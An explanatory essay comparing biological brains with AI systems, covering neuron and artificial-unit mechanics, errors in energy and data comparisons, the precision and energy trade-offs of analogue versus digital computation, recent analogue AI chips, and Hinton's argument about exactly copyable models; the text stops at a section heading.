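# How biological and artificial intelligence differ: analogue and digital computation, limits on inference, outside inputs and affordances

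## What is being compared when we compare brains with AI systems?

Brains and artificial neural networks both learn by changing the strength of connections between many small units. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could carry out simple calculations. The psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting a number on each of its connections. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* traces this history to present-day AI, and also quotes the historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the 1943 picture "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems.

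The AI systems that people now compare with brains are large neural networks, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the software agents and robots built on them. Some people conclude from the comparison that digital machines will surpass brains, and others that no machine of this kind can do what a living thing does. Both conclusions depend on exactly what is being compared.

### A neuron and its artificial namesake

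A neuron is a cell specialised for electrical signalling. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* (2025) lists three parts that most neurons have: dendrites, branches that receive signals; the soma, or cell body; and the axon, a fibre that carries signals away, sometimes over several centimetres and to more than 10,000 other neurons. The cell keeps ions at different concentrations inside and outside its membrane, which creates a resting voltage of about 60 to 70 millivolts across it. Incoming signals push that voltage towards or away from a threshold. When the voltage crosses the threshold, the cell produces a spike, a voltage reversal that lasts only milliseconds and travels down the axon.

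When a spike reaches the end of the axon, it triggers the release of chemicals that drift across a narrow gap at the synapse, the junction with the next cell. Some, such as glutamate, make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, while others, such as GABA, make it less likely. Each step of this transmission is partly random. According to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, the human brain has 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. The average neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. The brain seems to store much of what it learns through lasting changes in the size of synapses, the amount of chemical they release, and which cells they connect.

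An artificial neuron is a piece of arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each input has a weight, w₁ to wₙ, which is also a number. The program multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.4. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.6. If both weights had the opposite sign, the sum would be −0.6 and the output would be zero. Engineers arrange such units in layers, with the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. Stacking layers helps only because f is nonlinear, since a stack of plain weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Language models add a mechanism called attention, which scores how much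 each part of the input should count when the network processes another part.

The output y originally stood for a neuron's firing rate, but the artificial unit leaves out much of what a neuron does. Dendrites, for example, do some computing themselves. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes channels in dendrites that open fully only when glutamate arrives while the membrane voltage is already raised, so signals that arrive together amplify one another, while signals that arrive late or in the wrong order have little effect. A weighted sum does not represent timing or order. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. The brain also has neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and change the behaviour of whole regions over seconds to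 minutes, and most artificial networks have no equivalent.

Synapses and the weights in artificial neural networks are fairly close in precision. Measured synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to about 4.7 bits, and engineers can now store a weight in 4 bits, which allows 16 values. Olin-Ammentorp adds that the synapse figure covers only shape and leaves out other properties, such as the probability of neurotransmitter release. Physically, a synapse stays in place, while a weight is a stored number that a computer can move or copy without loss. In most chips, an artificial neuron is a set of instructions that a processor carries out rather than a physical object.

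### Training, inference, tokens

A network's weights hold what it has learned, and they change during training. Training a language model starts with random weights and a large body of text. The network predicts the next piece of text, and the training program measures the error. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the whole process a very large number of times. Brains also change their synapses, but *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025), which builds a language system without backpropagation, notes that no one has ever observed the procedure in an animal brain.

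Engineers call running a trained model to get an output "inference". In logic and psychology, an inference is a conclusion that someone draws from evidence. A model that writes a limerick is performing inference in the engineers' sense, whether or not it does anything like drawing a conclusion. It is safer to use "reasoning" for the older sense and "inference" only for the engineers' sense.

Language models handle text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers and produces one token. The software adds that token to the input and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, and it acts as a short-term memory. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' published specifications, lists windows of about a million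 tokens for the leading models of that month. Text in the window does not ordinarily change the weights, so what a user explains in one conversation is gone in the next unless software stores it and feeds it back in. Brains do not have separate phases for learning and use. A person can use a new fact at once, and the event that supplied it also begins to change the synapses.

The roundup also reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, a current model, has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 71 billion are active at a time. That is far fewer weights than a brain has synapses, but comparing the two counts directly assumes that a weight and a synapse do the same amount of work, and there is little anatomical reason to think so.

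Computation is analogue when a continuous physical quantity, such as a voltage, represents the value. It is digital when circuits restore signals at each step to one of a few fixed levels, so that small errors do not build up. Today's AI chips are digital. Brains are harder to classify because each spike is all-or-none, but the timing and frequency of spikes can vary continuously. Cobb's example in Quanta Magazine is a maggot neuron that fires faster the further the body stretches. An affordance is an action that something makes possible for a particular agent, such as climbing a low step, for an adult. Whether an algorithm can find new affordances is disputed. A non-AI input is anything an AI system needs that AI does not produce, such as chips, power, human data, human labour or experiments.

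### What frontier systems could do in late 2026

The most capable models of November 2026, among them OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, could finish long technical tasks, but their performance was uneven. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model has even odds of success. It measures difficulty, not how long the software runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relaying The Information, puts the result at about a human working week, doubling every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lagged behind. When METR had models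 design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from everyday work are also lower than those from test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that take two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that the benchmark curves badly overstate what AI can do in practice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz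 lines with a 96% success rate, which is impressive, though the task is narrow.

### Three errors of comparison

People often compare brains with AI systems by power alone. The brain runs on about 20 watts and a single high-end AI chip on hundreds, but watts measure how fast a system uses energy, not how much work it does with it. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* relies on such a comparison when it states that a live conversation with a model like ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a whole brain. The array of chips in that comparison can serve many conversations at once, so attributing its full power to one conversation overstates what that conversation uses. Olin-Ammentorp instead compares energy per word, and finds that the chips use less than the brain if they process many users' requests together.

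Comparing energy per unit of work still requires deciding what counts as work. The Transmitter's column says its own comparison is too favourable to the machine, because only a small part of the brain's energy goes into holding a conversation. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole 20 watts towards producing words, because a brain cannot switch off its senses or its upkeep of the body while it talks. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. An estimate of the energy needed for a person to answer should include the whole brain (and arguably the rest of the body), while an estimate of how efficiently neural tissue handles language should exclude most of the brain.

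A related mistake is to compare one brain with all the running copies of a model. A person has one brain, which mostly attends to one thing at a time, while a model is a set of weights that a company can load onto any number of machines, each of which may handle dozens of conversations at once. Claims that a model has answered millions of questions in a day therefore describe many running copies, and the fair comparison is with a workforce. Some agent products make this harder to see. According to TecAdmin, Google's Gemini 4 Neon can direct a group of smaller models that work in parallel, so even one user's task may involve many running copies.

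A comparison should distinguish the properties of a model's weights, a single running copy, and the whole fleet of copies. Breadth of knowledge belongs to the weights, so every copy has it. The speed of a single answer belongs to one running copy, and adding copies does not increase it. Total output belongs to the fleet and depends on how many chips its owner can pay for. Crediting one copy with the fleet's output makes it look far more productive than it is, while attributing the fleet's electricity use to one conversation makes it look far less efficient. Copying is still a real advantage that brains lack, and it should be counted separately.

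A column in The Transmitter reports estimates that models like GPT-4 trained on dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more data than a toddler needs in order to speak. This comparison correctly describes how much data each takes in, but it is an incomplete measure of how well each learns, because a language model starts from random weights and a newborn's wiring is not random. The column attributes the gap to some 500 million years of evolution, whose results each animal inherits through its genome as instructions for building circuits that already work. The closest counterpart to a newborn is therefore a network that has already had a good deal of training.

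It is unclear whether the brain's training covers one lifetime or hundreds of millions of years of evolution, a question raised in Quanta Magazine. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, says in the same article that his field still debates what is being compared, and wonders whether it is "apples to oranges". Ignoring evolution makes a child's learning look miraculous, but counting every ancestor's whole experience overstates the brain's training, since nearly all of what those animals saw and did left no trace in anybody's genes. An AI model has an inheritance too, because people designed its architecture and wrote most of the text it learned from.

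### Birds and aeroplanes

Even in a fair comparison, a difference between a brain and a network, for instance in how they learn, does not by itself show that the network lacks something it needs. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, makes this point with an analogy to flight. Someone who dissected birds, bats and insects would conclude that flying requires flapping wings, and could test the idea, as Icarus did, by strapping on feathers and jumping. Other people looked for principles of flight that did not depend on any particular animal, and arrived at aerodynamics and the aeroplane, which flies without flapping. The textbook adds that birds are still much better at flying through forests.

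A difference in mechanism between brains and AI systems is not in itself a deficit, but it may become one in a particular setting, and the way to find out is to compare how both perform on a specific task. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, says in Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain. The anatomy supports him if he means that they reason differently. If he means that there are problems they cannot solve, he needs to say which ones, and results such as METR's on judgement are better evidence of such limits than any fact about dendrites.

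The analogy with flight is weakened by the lack of an agreed theory of intelligence. Flight has such a theory and an obvious test, so it is easier to say in advance which features are essential, like wings, and which are incidental, like feathers. The gaps between natural and artificial systems also change over time. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of the carrier pigeon, which for centuries took single small parcels from one point to another, a job no aeroplane could do until engineers built drones.

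## What does analogue computation gain and lose against digital?

An analogue circuit can compute an artificial neuron's weighted sum with a few resistors and a wire. Each input is a voltage, and each weight is a resistor's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, so each resistor multiplies an input by its weight. When the resistors feed one wire, their currents add up to the weighted sum, because charge cannot disappear at a junction (Kirchhoff's current law).

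For the neuron with inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 0.8 and −0.4, an analogue circuit would apply 1 volt to a component with a conductance of 0.8 microsiemens and 0.5 volts to one of 0.4 microsiemens, which gives currents of 0.8 and 0.2 microamperes. A conductance cannot be negative, so the current for the negative weight runs down a second wire, and the circuit subtracts it to get 0.6, as before. A digital circuit needs far more parts. Sarpeshkar, in *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*, a patent filed in 1999, counts 224 transistors in a typical digital circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, while an analogue circuit can add two numbers with one wire.

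Engineers run a whole layer by arranging the components in a grid called a crossbar. Every row carries one input, every column collects the sum for one neuron, and the component at each crossing holds one weight. The grid multiplies the input vector x by the weight matrix W in a single step, y = Wx. Engineers call this in-memory computing because the weights stay in place during the calculation. *ROMER* (2026), a paper on running language models on such hardware, describes grids built from memory devices that keep their conductance when the power is off. It also explains that a crossbar can hold the intermediate results that attention stores.

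### Noise and restoration

Analogue values can in theory be arbitrarily precise, but the survey *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018) lists noise, non-linear behaviour, temperature and imperfect control over components as practical limits on their precision. Errors also accumulate, since each stage of an analogue circuit processes the previous stage's errors along with the signal and adds its own. If every stage adds an independent random error of 1% of the full range, the typical error after 100 stages is 10%, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. Systematic errors grow faster. If 100 amplifiers in a chain each boost the signal 1% too much, the final signal is 2.7 times as large as it should be.

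Digital circuits avoid this build-up by restoring the signal at every stage. Suppose 0 volts stands for zero, 1 volt stands for one, and the threshold is 0.5 volts. A gate that receives 0.9 volts treats it as a one and puts out 1 volt, so the 0.1-volt error goes no further. Restoration can also use more than two levels. Sarpeshkar's patent includes a circuit that compares a signal with three thresholds and resets it to the nearest of four levels.

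Restoring a signal discards its exact position between two thresholds, so restoration can only protect values that were discrete to begin with. It also fails if noise carries the signal across a threshold, because the gate then outputs a clean but wrong value. The Transmitter's column points out that one flipped bit can cause catastrophic failure in a digital computer, so these machines use a great deal of energy to keep zeros and ones apart.

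### The price of one more bit

*Analog Versus Digital* (1998), by the electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, is the best-known comparison of how the two forms of computation use energy and other resources. The comparison depends on precision. A value with b bits of precision has 2ᵇ distinguishable levels, so each extra bit halves the gap between neighbouring levels, and an analogue circuit has to halve its noise to match.

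Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, explains what halving the noise costs. The voltage on a capacitor fluctuates because of heat, by an amount proportional to √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. Halving the fluctuation takes four times the capacitance, and charging four times the capacitance to the same voltage takes four times the energy. The energy therefore grows with precision as

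E ∝ 4ᵇ = 2²ᵇ

Each extra bit multiplies it by 4, so going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies it by 256, and going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies it by 65,536. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (Cressman and Sarpeshkar, 2026) gives the second figure for addition.

A digital circuit gains precision by using more one-bit parts, which can be as noisy as the existing ones. A 16-bit adder needs about twice as many parts as an 8-bit adder. The number of parts grows faster in a multiplier, because every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. A simple 4-bit multiplier forms 16 one-bit products and an 8-bit multiplier forms 64, so doubling the number of bits takes about four times as many parts.

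These growth rates mean that analogue circuits can use fewer resources than digital ones at low precision but must use more at high precision. The table shows this for an imaginary analogue multiplier that uses a tenth of the resources of a digital one at 4 bits. All figures are multiples of the 4-bit digital multiplier's resource use.

| Precision | Analogue multiplier | Digital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
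| 4 bits | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 bits | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 bits | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| 8 bits | 25.6 | 4 |

Here the analogue and digital lines cross between 6 and 7 bits. Murmann writes that real analogue circuits can typically beat digital ones below about 8 bits. The factor of 256 holds only where heat is the main source of noise. At low precision it often isn't, so the first few extra bits may take less energy in a real circuit. The 2015 review *Recent Development in Analog Computation* reports the same general pattern of exponential growth for analogue and polynomial growth for digital.

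Analogue devices do not inherently use less energy than digital ones. *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) compares a digital inverter with an analogue amplifier, each made of two transistors, and finds a supply voltage at which both draw the same power for the same bandwidth. On this account, analogue designs save energy when they need fewer transistors for a complex function and the application tolerates their errors. Digital remains the better choice when the application cannot tolerate those errors.

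Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient computer mixes analogue and digital computation, spreading information over many wires and needing only modest precision on each. Cressman and Sarpeshkar illustrate this with a machine that detects when it has received 4,096 pulses. A digital machine can count them with twelve one-bit units. An analogue machine can add a little charge to one capacitor with every pulse, but it has to distinguish 4,095 pulses from 4,096, which takes a large capacitor and low-noise amplifiers. A hybrid machine uses three small capacitors that each count to 16, which requires no more than 4 bits of precision. Whenever one fills up, it resets and sends a pulse to the next. Since 16 × 16 × 16 is 4,096, the third capacitor fills up on the 4,096th pulse.

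### The brain as a hybrid

A neuron also works roughly like a capacitor that gathers charge, fires at a threshold and resets. Sarpeshkar proposed that the brain owes much of its efficiency to hybrid computation, which mixes analogue and digital. Signals in the dendrites are graded, and currents from many synapses combine much as they do on the wire of a crossbar. The all-or-none spike renews itself as it travels along the axon, so it arrives at full strength even after several centimetres. This restores the spike's height, as a digital circuit restores a signal, but not its timing.

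*Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D converter* explores the hypothesis that a neuron is literally an analogue-to-digital converter, which encodes its summed input currents as a train of spikes that the next cell can decode by simple filtering. A converter has to sample faster than its input changes. The paper cites experiments in which the spike mechanism's timing was about ten times more precise than the dendrites' slow filtering would seem to require, as one would expect of a converter that samples faster than it needs to.

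The division of labour also makes sense as a way to save energy. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, draws on work by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy. The brain, they argue, uses spikes, which take more energy, where a message has to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

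Synapses can vary finely in size, but they are very unreliable at passing on individual spikes. The figure of 4.7 bits, which Olin-Ammentorp takes from measurements by Bartol and colleagues, describes only how finely the size can vary. According to The Transmitter's column, up to 90% of spikes fail to trigger any release of neurotransmitter, though the column cites no measurement for this. At a synapse with such a high failure rate, most spikes have no effect on the next cell, and the finely graded strength shows only in the average over many spikes or many synapses.

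Averaging can reduce this noise, but it takes many synapses. Suppose 100 synapses carry the same message and each has a 10% chance of releasing its transmitter. On average 10 will release it, with a standard deviation of 3, which is an error of 30%. With 400 synapses the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 6, an error of 15%. Halving the error takes four times as many synapses, just as halving it in a circuit takes four times the capacitance. Arithmetic at 16-bit precision would therefore take an impractical number of synapses, which may help explain why people do long division on paper.

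Noise may also be useful. Olin-Ammentorp cites work in which irregular firing lets neurons represent uncertainty or amplify weak signals, and notes that random release lets a synapse sample among possibilities. Engineers have used noise too. Cressman and Sarpeshkar describe an earlier chip that simulates random chemical reactions in cells. It gets its randomness from the natural noise of its transistor currents and runs on milliwatts. A digital computer has to calculate its random numbers, which is slow when there are many molecules to simulate.

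### How much precision AI needs

Whether this matters for AI depends on how many bits a neural network needs. Early large networks stored each weight in 32 or 64 bits, but many now run on 4-bit weights, well inside the range where analogue can outperform digital. Murmann adds that trained networks tolerate small errors when they run, and that developers can increase this tolerance by adding noise during training, so that the network learns weights that work despite it.

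Training itself needs more precision than inference, and Murmann puts the usual minimum at 8-bit floating-point numbers. One reason is that training makes a vast number of tiny corrections to the weights. If a weight can take only 16 values, a correction much smaller than the gap between two values leaves the weight unchanged, so the network doesn't learn from it. Analogue hardware therefore suits inference better than training.

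To compare a noisy analogue circuit with a digital one, engineers need to express noise in bits. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) does so by asking how coarsely a digital circuit would have to round its numbers to produce errors of the same variance. Rounding to steps of size Δ gives errors with a variance of about Δ²/12. A circuit with a range R and random noise of standard deviation σ therefore has an equivalent precision of

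B = log₂(R / (σ√12))

Noise of 1% of the range is equivalent to a precision of about 4.9 bits, close to the estimate for the size of a synapse. The paper also finds that the equivalent precision differs between a network's layers, and notes that the layers most sensitive to errors do not necessarily get the most precision.

Precision matters in the readout as well as in the weights. A column of a crossbar may add up hundreds of products, and the circuit then has to read the total. Murmann considers a network with single-bit inputs and weights. With 256 rows and a 1-volt supply, one count corresponds to about 4 millivolts. Simulations suggest that such a network can tolerate random errors of about that size, which a circuit designer can easily stay within.

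However, low precision also reduces the energy that digital arithmetic uses. In Murmann's one-bit example, the analogue chips use about 4 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) or less for each multiplication and addition, and digital chips with a similar layout come close. He concludes that analogue does not necessarily offer a major improvement for one-bit networks and sees more promise at around 4 bits. Most of the research on running networks with 4-bit weights was done for digital processors, so every improvement in digital rounding narrows analogue's advantage.

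### Analogue AI chips in 2025 and 2026

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an analogue computing prototype from IBM and the memory maker Micron, which bonds a logic chip to a wafer of 3D flash, the layered memory used in solid-state drives. The team set each flash cell to one of 16 conductances and used four cells for every weight so that both inputs and weights could be negative. The prototype's total error is similar to that of a digital chip with 8-bit inputs and weights of between 3 and 4 bits.

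The team tested the analogue chip with an image classifier of 11 million weights. The chip did only the matrix multiplications, and ordinary software did the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 categories, the classifier was right 95.96% of the time, against 96.39% when run entirely in software. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it scored 76.57% against 79.8%. It made about 12% more errors than the software version on CIFAR-10 and 16% more on CIFAR-100. The gap in accuracy was much larger on CIFAR-100, at 3.23 percentage points against 0.43, largely because both versions make far more errors on that harder test.

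The chip performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule. Narayanan and colleagues compare it with other recent chips.

| Chip | Weights held | Weights per mm² | Trillion operations per joule | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, analogue (2026) | 24 million | 4.8 million | 4.2 | 0.43 points (CIFAR-10), 3.23 (CIFAR-100) |
| Phase-change memory, analogue (2023) | 4 million | 28,000 | 9.76 | 0.86 points (CIFAR-10) |
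| Resistive memory, analogue (2025) | 64,000 | 3,900 | 20.7 | 1.6 points (handwritten digits) |
| Static memory, digital (2026) | 128,000 | 137,000 | 62.84 | not stated |

The most efficient chip in the table is digital, with 8-bit weights. It is about 15 times as efficient per operation as the flash chip, and more precise. That figure overstates its advantage because it leaves out the energy for loading new weights, and the chip can hold only 128,000 weights. Running the 11-million-weight classifier would take about 84 of these chips, or one chip reloaded about 84 times.

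The flash chip's strength is its density. A language model with 2.4 trillion weights, like Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, would need about half a square metre of silicon at this density, and more than 80 square metres at the phase-change chip's density. Flash suits weights that rarely change, because its cells wear out after a limited number of rewrites. An image classifier is a much easier test than a large language model, though, so we can't tell from the small losses of accuracy here how well a model of that size would perform.

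Density matters because moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. Murmann gives about 75 femtojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition in a digital chip, and about 1,000 for fetching one byte from a small memory nearby. A chip that keeps its weights in place saves most of the energy spent moving data, whether it calculates in analogue or digital form. Data centres also reduce this energy use by using each weight they load for many users' requests. The case for analogue is therefore weaker in data centres than in a robot or a hearing aid, which has only one user.

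Analogue chips also have to convert signals, because their inputs arrive as digital numbers and their outputs go back into digital circuits. Every column of a crossbar therefore needs an analogue-to-digital converter to read its output. One conversion covers all the multiplications in a column, so its energy is shared among them. If a conversion uses as much energy as 100 multiplications, it uses ten times as much as all the multiplications in a column of 10 rows, but only a tenth as much as those in a column of 1,000. However, longer columns produce a wider range of sums, and reading those to the same accuracy takes a higher-resolution converter, which uses more energy.

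In the flash chip, each converter counts how many times the incoming current fills a small capacitor. The chip splits each 8-bit input into several slices, and the capacitor is usually part full at the end of a slice. Discarding that charge loses part of the answer, so the designers added a circuit that keeps it for the next slice, which markedly reduced the error. The circuits for input, conversion, storage and control take up 5 square millimetres, while the flash cells beneath them take up about 0.25. The team expects to shrink these circuits considerably, since the prototype includes extra parts for testing.

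Olin-Ammentorp concludes that analogue in-memory chips can succeed only if they avoid most of this conversion, either by staying analogue from one layer to the next or by using signals that are easier to convert, such as the timing of pulses. Noise builds up while signals stay analogue, so a designer has to choose how many stages to run before restoring the signal.

Other groups are trying to get high precision out of imprecise analogue parts. Joshua Yang's group at the University of Southern California has developed a circuit architecture for this purpose. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, quotes him as claiming "orders of magnitude higher efficiency, and similar precision" compared with digital. This is a developer's claim about his own design, and it would be more persuasive if the resources used for conversion between analogue and digital signals were reported separately.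 The approach is compatible with the view of Sarpeshkar, who argues that high precision on a single wire takes a lot of resources but that many rough components can share the work.

### Does the material matter?

Chirimuuta argues from the brain's efficiency that digital hardware will not feasibly reproduce human cognition. In this argument, a system is practically medium independent if engineers could feasibly implement a formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and if that description accounts for everything the system is known to do. Laptops and most analogue computers meet this definition. For example, a mechanical integrator works as well with a plastic disc as with a metal one. Chirimuuta thinks the brain is not practically medium independent.

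A person who signals by holding a forearm either up or down sends one bit. Using the arm's angle can send many more, but the code then depends on how an arm moves and would be hard to transfer to a lamp. A system that exploits more of its material's peculiarities gets more information out of that material, but is also tied more closely to it. Brains evolved under severe limits on energy, so natural selection favoured using whatever chemistry cells already had, and nothing favoured keeping the brain's function separate from its substance. A description detailed enough to capture the resulting brain would take too many resources to run on anything else.

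Functionalists reply that something is a mind because of how its parts are organised, whatever they are made of. Chirimuuta discusses several philosophers who defend a version of this view about computation. Gualtiero Piccinini and Neal Anderson point to the success of artificial networks in modelling the visual system, which suggests that the same computations, or similar enough ones, can run in both brains and machines. Zoe Drayson accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, but denies that the computation itself depends on them, since computation is by definition the carrying out of a formal system.

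Chirimuuta answers that a successful model shows only that scientists can leave details out for some purpose, not that the brain carries out a formal system or that the omitted details do nothing. And even if Drayson is right in principle, an equivalent machine is of little use if it would need a data centre the size of Asia. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation that seems to support this. The calculation uses the energy consumption of the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, and estimates that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

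That calculation estimates what it would take to copy the biology, so it settles the matter only if thinking needs all the biology it includes. Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and Chirimuuta cites a study by Arkhipov and colleagues in which a very simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. Spikes are also a difficulty for the argument. An all-or-none spike uses a lot of energy and gives up the information its height could carry, so evolution did sometimes favour an inefficient signal that ignores most of the medium's peculiarities. Chirimuuta allows for this by accepting that the need to control noise limits how much of its material a brain can exploit. But we can't work out from efficiency alone how far this exception extends.

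A digital system could be much less efficient than a brain and still be practical to run. If it used a million times as much power as a 20-watt brain, it would draw 20 megawatts, which a large data centre can supply. Chirimuuta's conclusion depends on a much larger ratio, and she says that nobody has yet made the estimates that would establish one. Her conclusion also applies only to what she calls human-like AGI, a machine that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's algorithms. She leaves open whether neural networks could have, or already have, an "alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence. So even if her argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect a digital system to fail at any particular task.

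## What follows from the fact that AI models can be copied exactly?

A digital computer can copy a model's weights without error, because its circuits restore every bit to a clear 0 or 1. Two chips with the same weights then do the same calculation, which no two brains can do. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, argues from this difference in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

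### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton says engineers wanted computers that do exactly what a person tells them, so they built chips that all behave alike. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but it means a program can be copied exactly and outlive any machine it runs on. If a data centre burns down, its owner can load the saved weights onto other chips and keep running the same model. Hinton calls such a model immortal.

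A machine could learn without being exactly copyable. It could use low-power analogue parts, each slightly different from the next, and learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. The settings it learned would work badly on another device. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which proposes a learning rule suited to such machines, describes mortal computation as a case where software and hardware are no longer clearly separate. Brains are mortal in this sense. A complete list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless to anyone else, because other people's neurons have different shapes and connections.

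Mortal machines can still pass on knowledge by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph a 90% probability of being "wolf", 9% "husky" and almost nothing for "teapot". A student that copies all these numbers learns that wolves look like huskies, which it could not have learned from the label "wolf" alone. Distillation also works between networks of different designs, but the student needs many examples. Human education, which Hinton calls slow and painful, is harder still because people can't show each other their probabilities and have to teach with words and demonstrations.

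Identical copies can share what they learn much more directly than people can. Each copy processes different data and computes how its weights should change, and then every copy applies the average of those changes. If three copies compute changes of +0.04, +0.01 and −0.02 to a particular weight, all three add 0.01, so they stay identical. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Geoffrey Hinton*, he finds it strange that GPT-4 has so much knowledge, given that people have far more synapses than such models have weights. "Thousands of times" is his impression rather than a measurement, but the models clearly have knowledge of more subjects than any person does.

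Analogue hardware does not have to be mortal. The IBM and Micron flash chip described earlier runs weights that came from software, and its makers could load the same weights onto a second chip with some loss of accuracy. Even a chip that had learned in place might be partly copyable. *Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a pseudonymous post and discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests scanning the trained chip, building a rough replica from the scan and then using distillation to correct it. This might preserve more than distillation alone, though nobody in the discussion offers a test of the idea.

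### A sentence against a weight update

Hinton's argument is partly about bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass from one learner to another. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so a sentence of 100 letters carries about 100 bits. An update to a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. The ratio is

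(10¹² × 16) / 100 = 1.6 × 10¹¹

A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to convey as many bits as one such update. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send the update in less than three minutes. Hinton sometimes uses a lower figure. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", which would make the ratio 10¹⁰.

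Counting bits in this way doesn't measure how much anyone learns. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved a language model of 7.6 billion weights at school maths problems by training only 13 numbers. These take up 26 bytes (208 bits), about as much as two sentences. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%, although a table in the same paper puts its score before this training at 88.2%, which would make the gain much smaller. The 13 numbers control a fixed pattern of adjustments across the network, so they are useless without the existing weights. They probably bring out an ability the model mostly had, and the team notes that models of this family may have been trained on similar problems earlier. Similarly, a sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the language and the subject.

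The same experiment shows how little information a large update can contain. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and a program rewards it for a right answer. Because the reward is either given or withheld, each attempt supplies at most one bit. If a thousand copies make a thousand attempts each, they collect at most a million bits of reward, even if they change a trillion weights. Copies that read text take in far more information, because they learn from every token they fail to predict.

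### How much of an update is redundant

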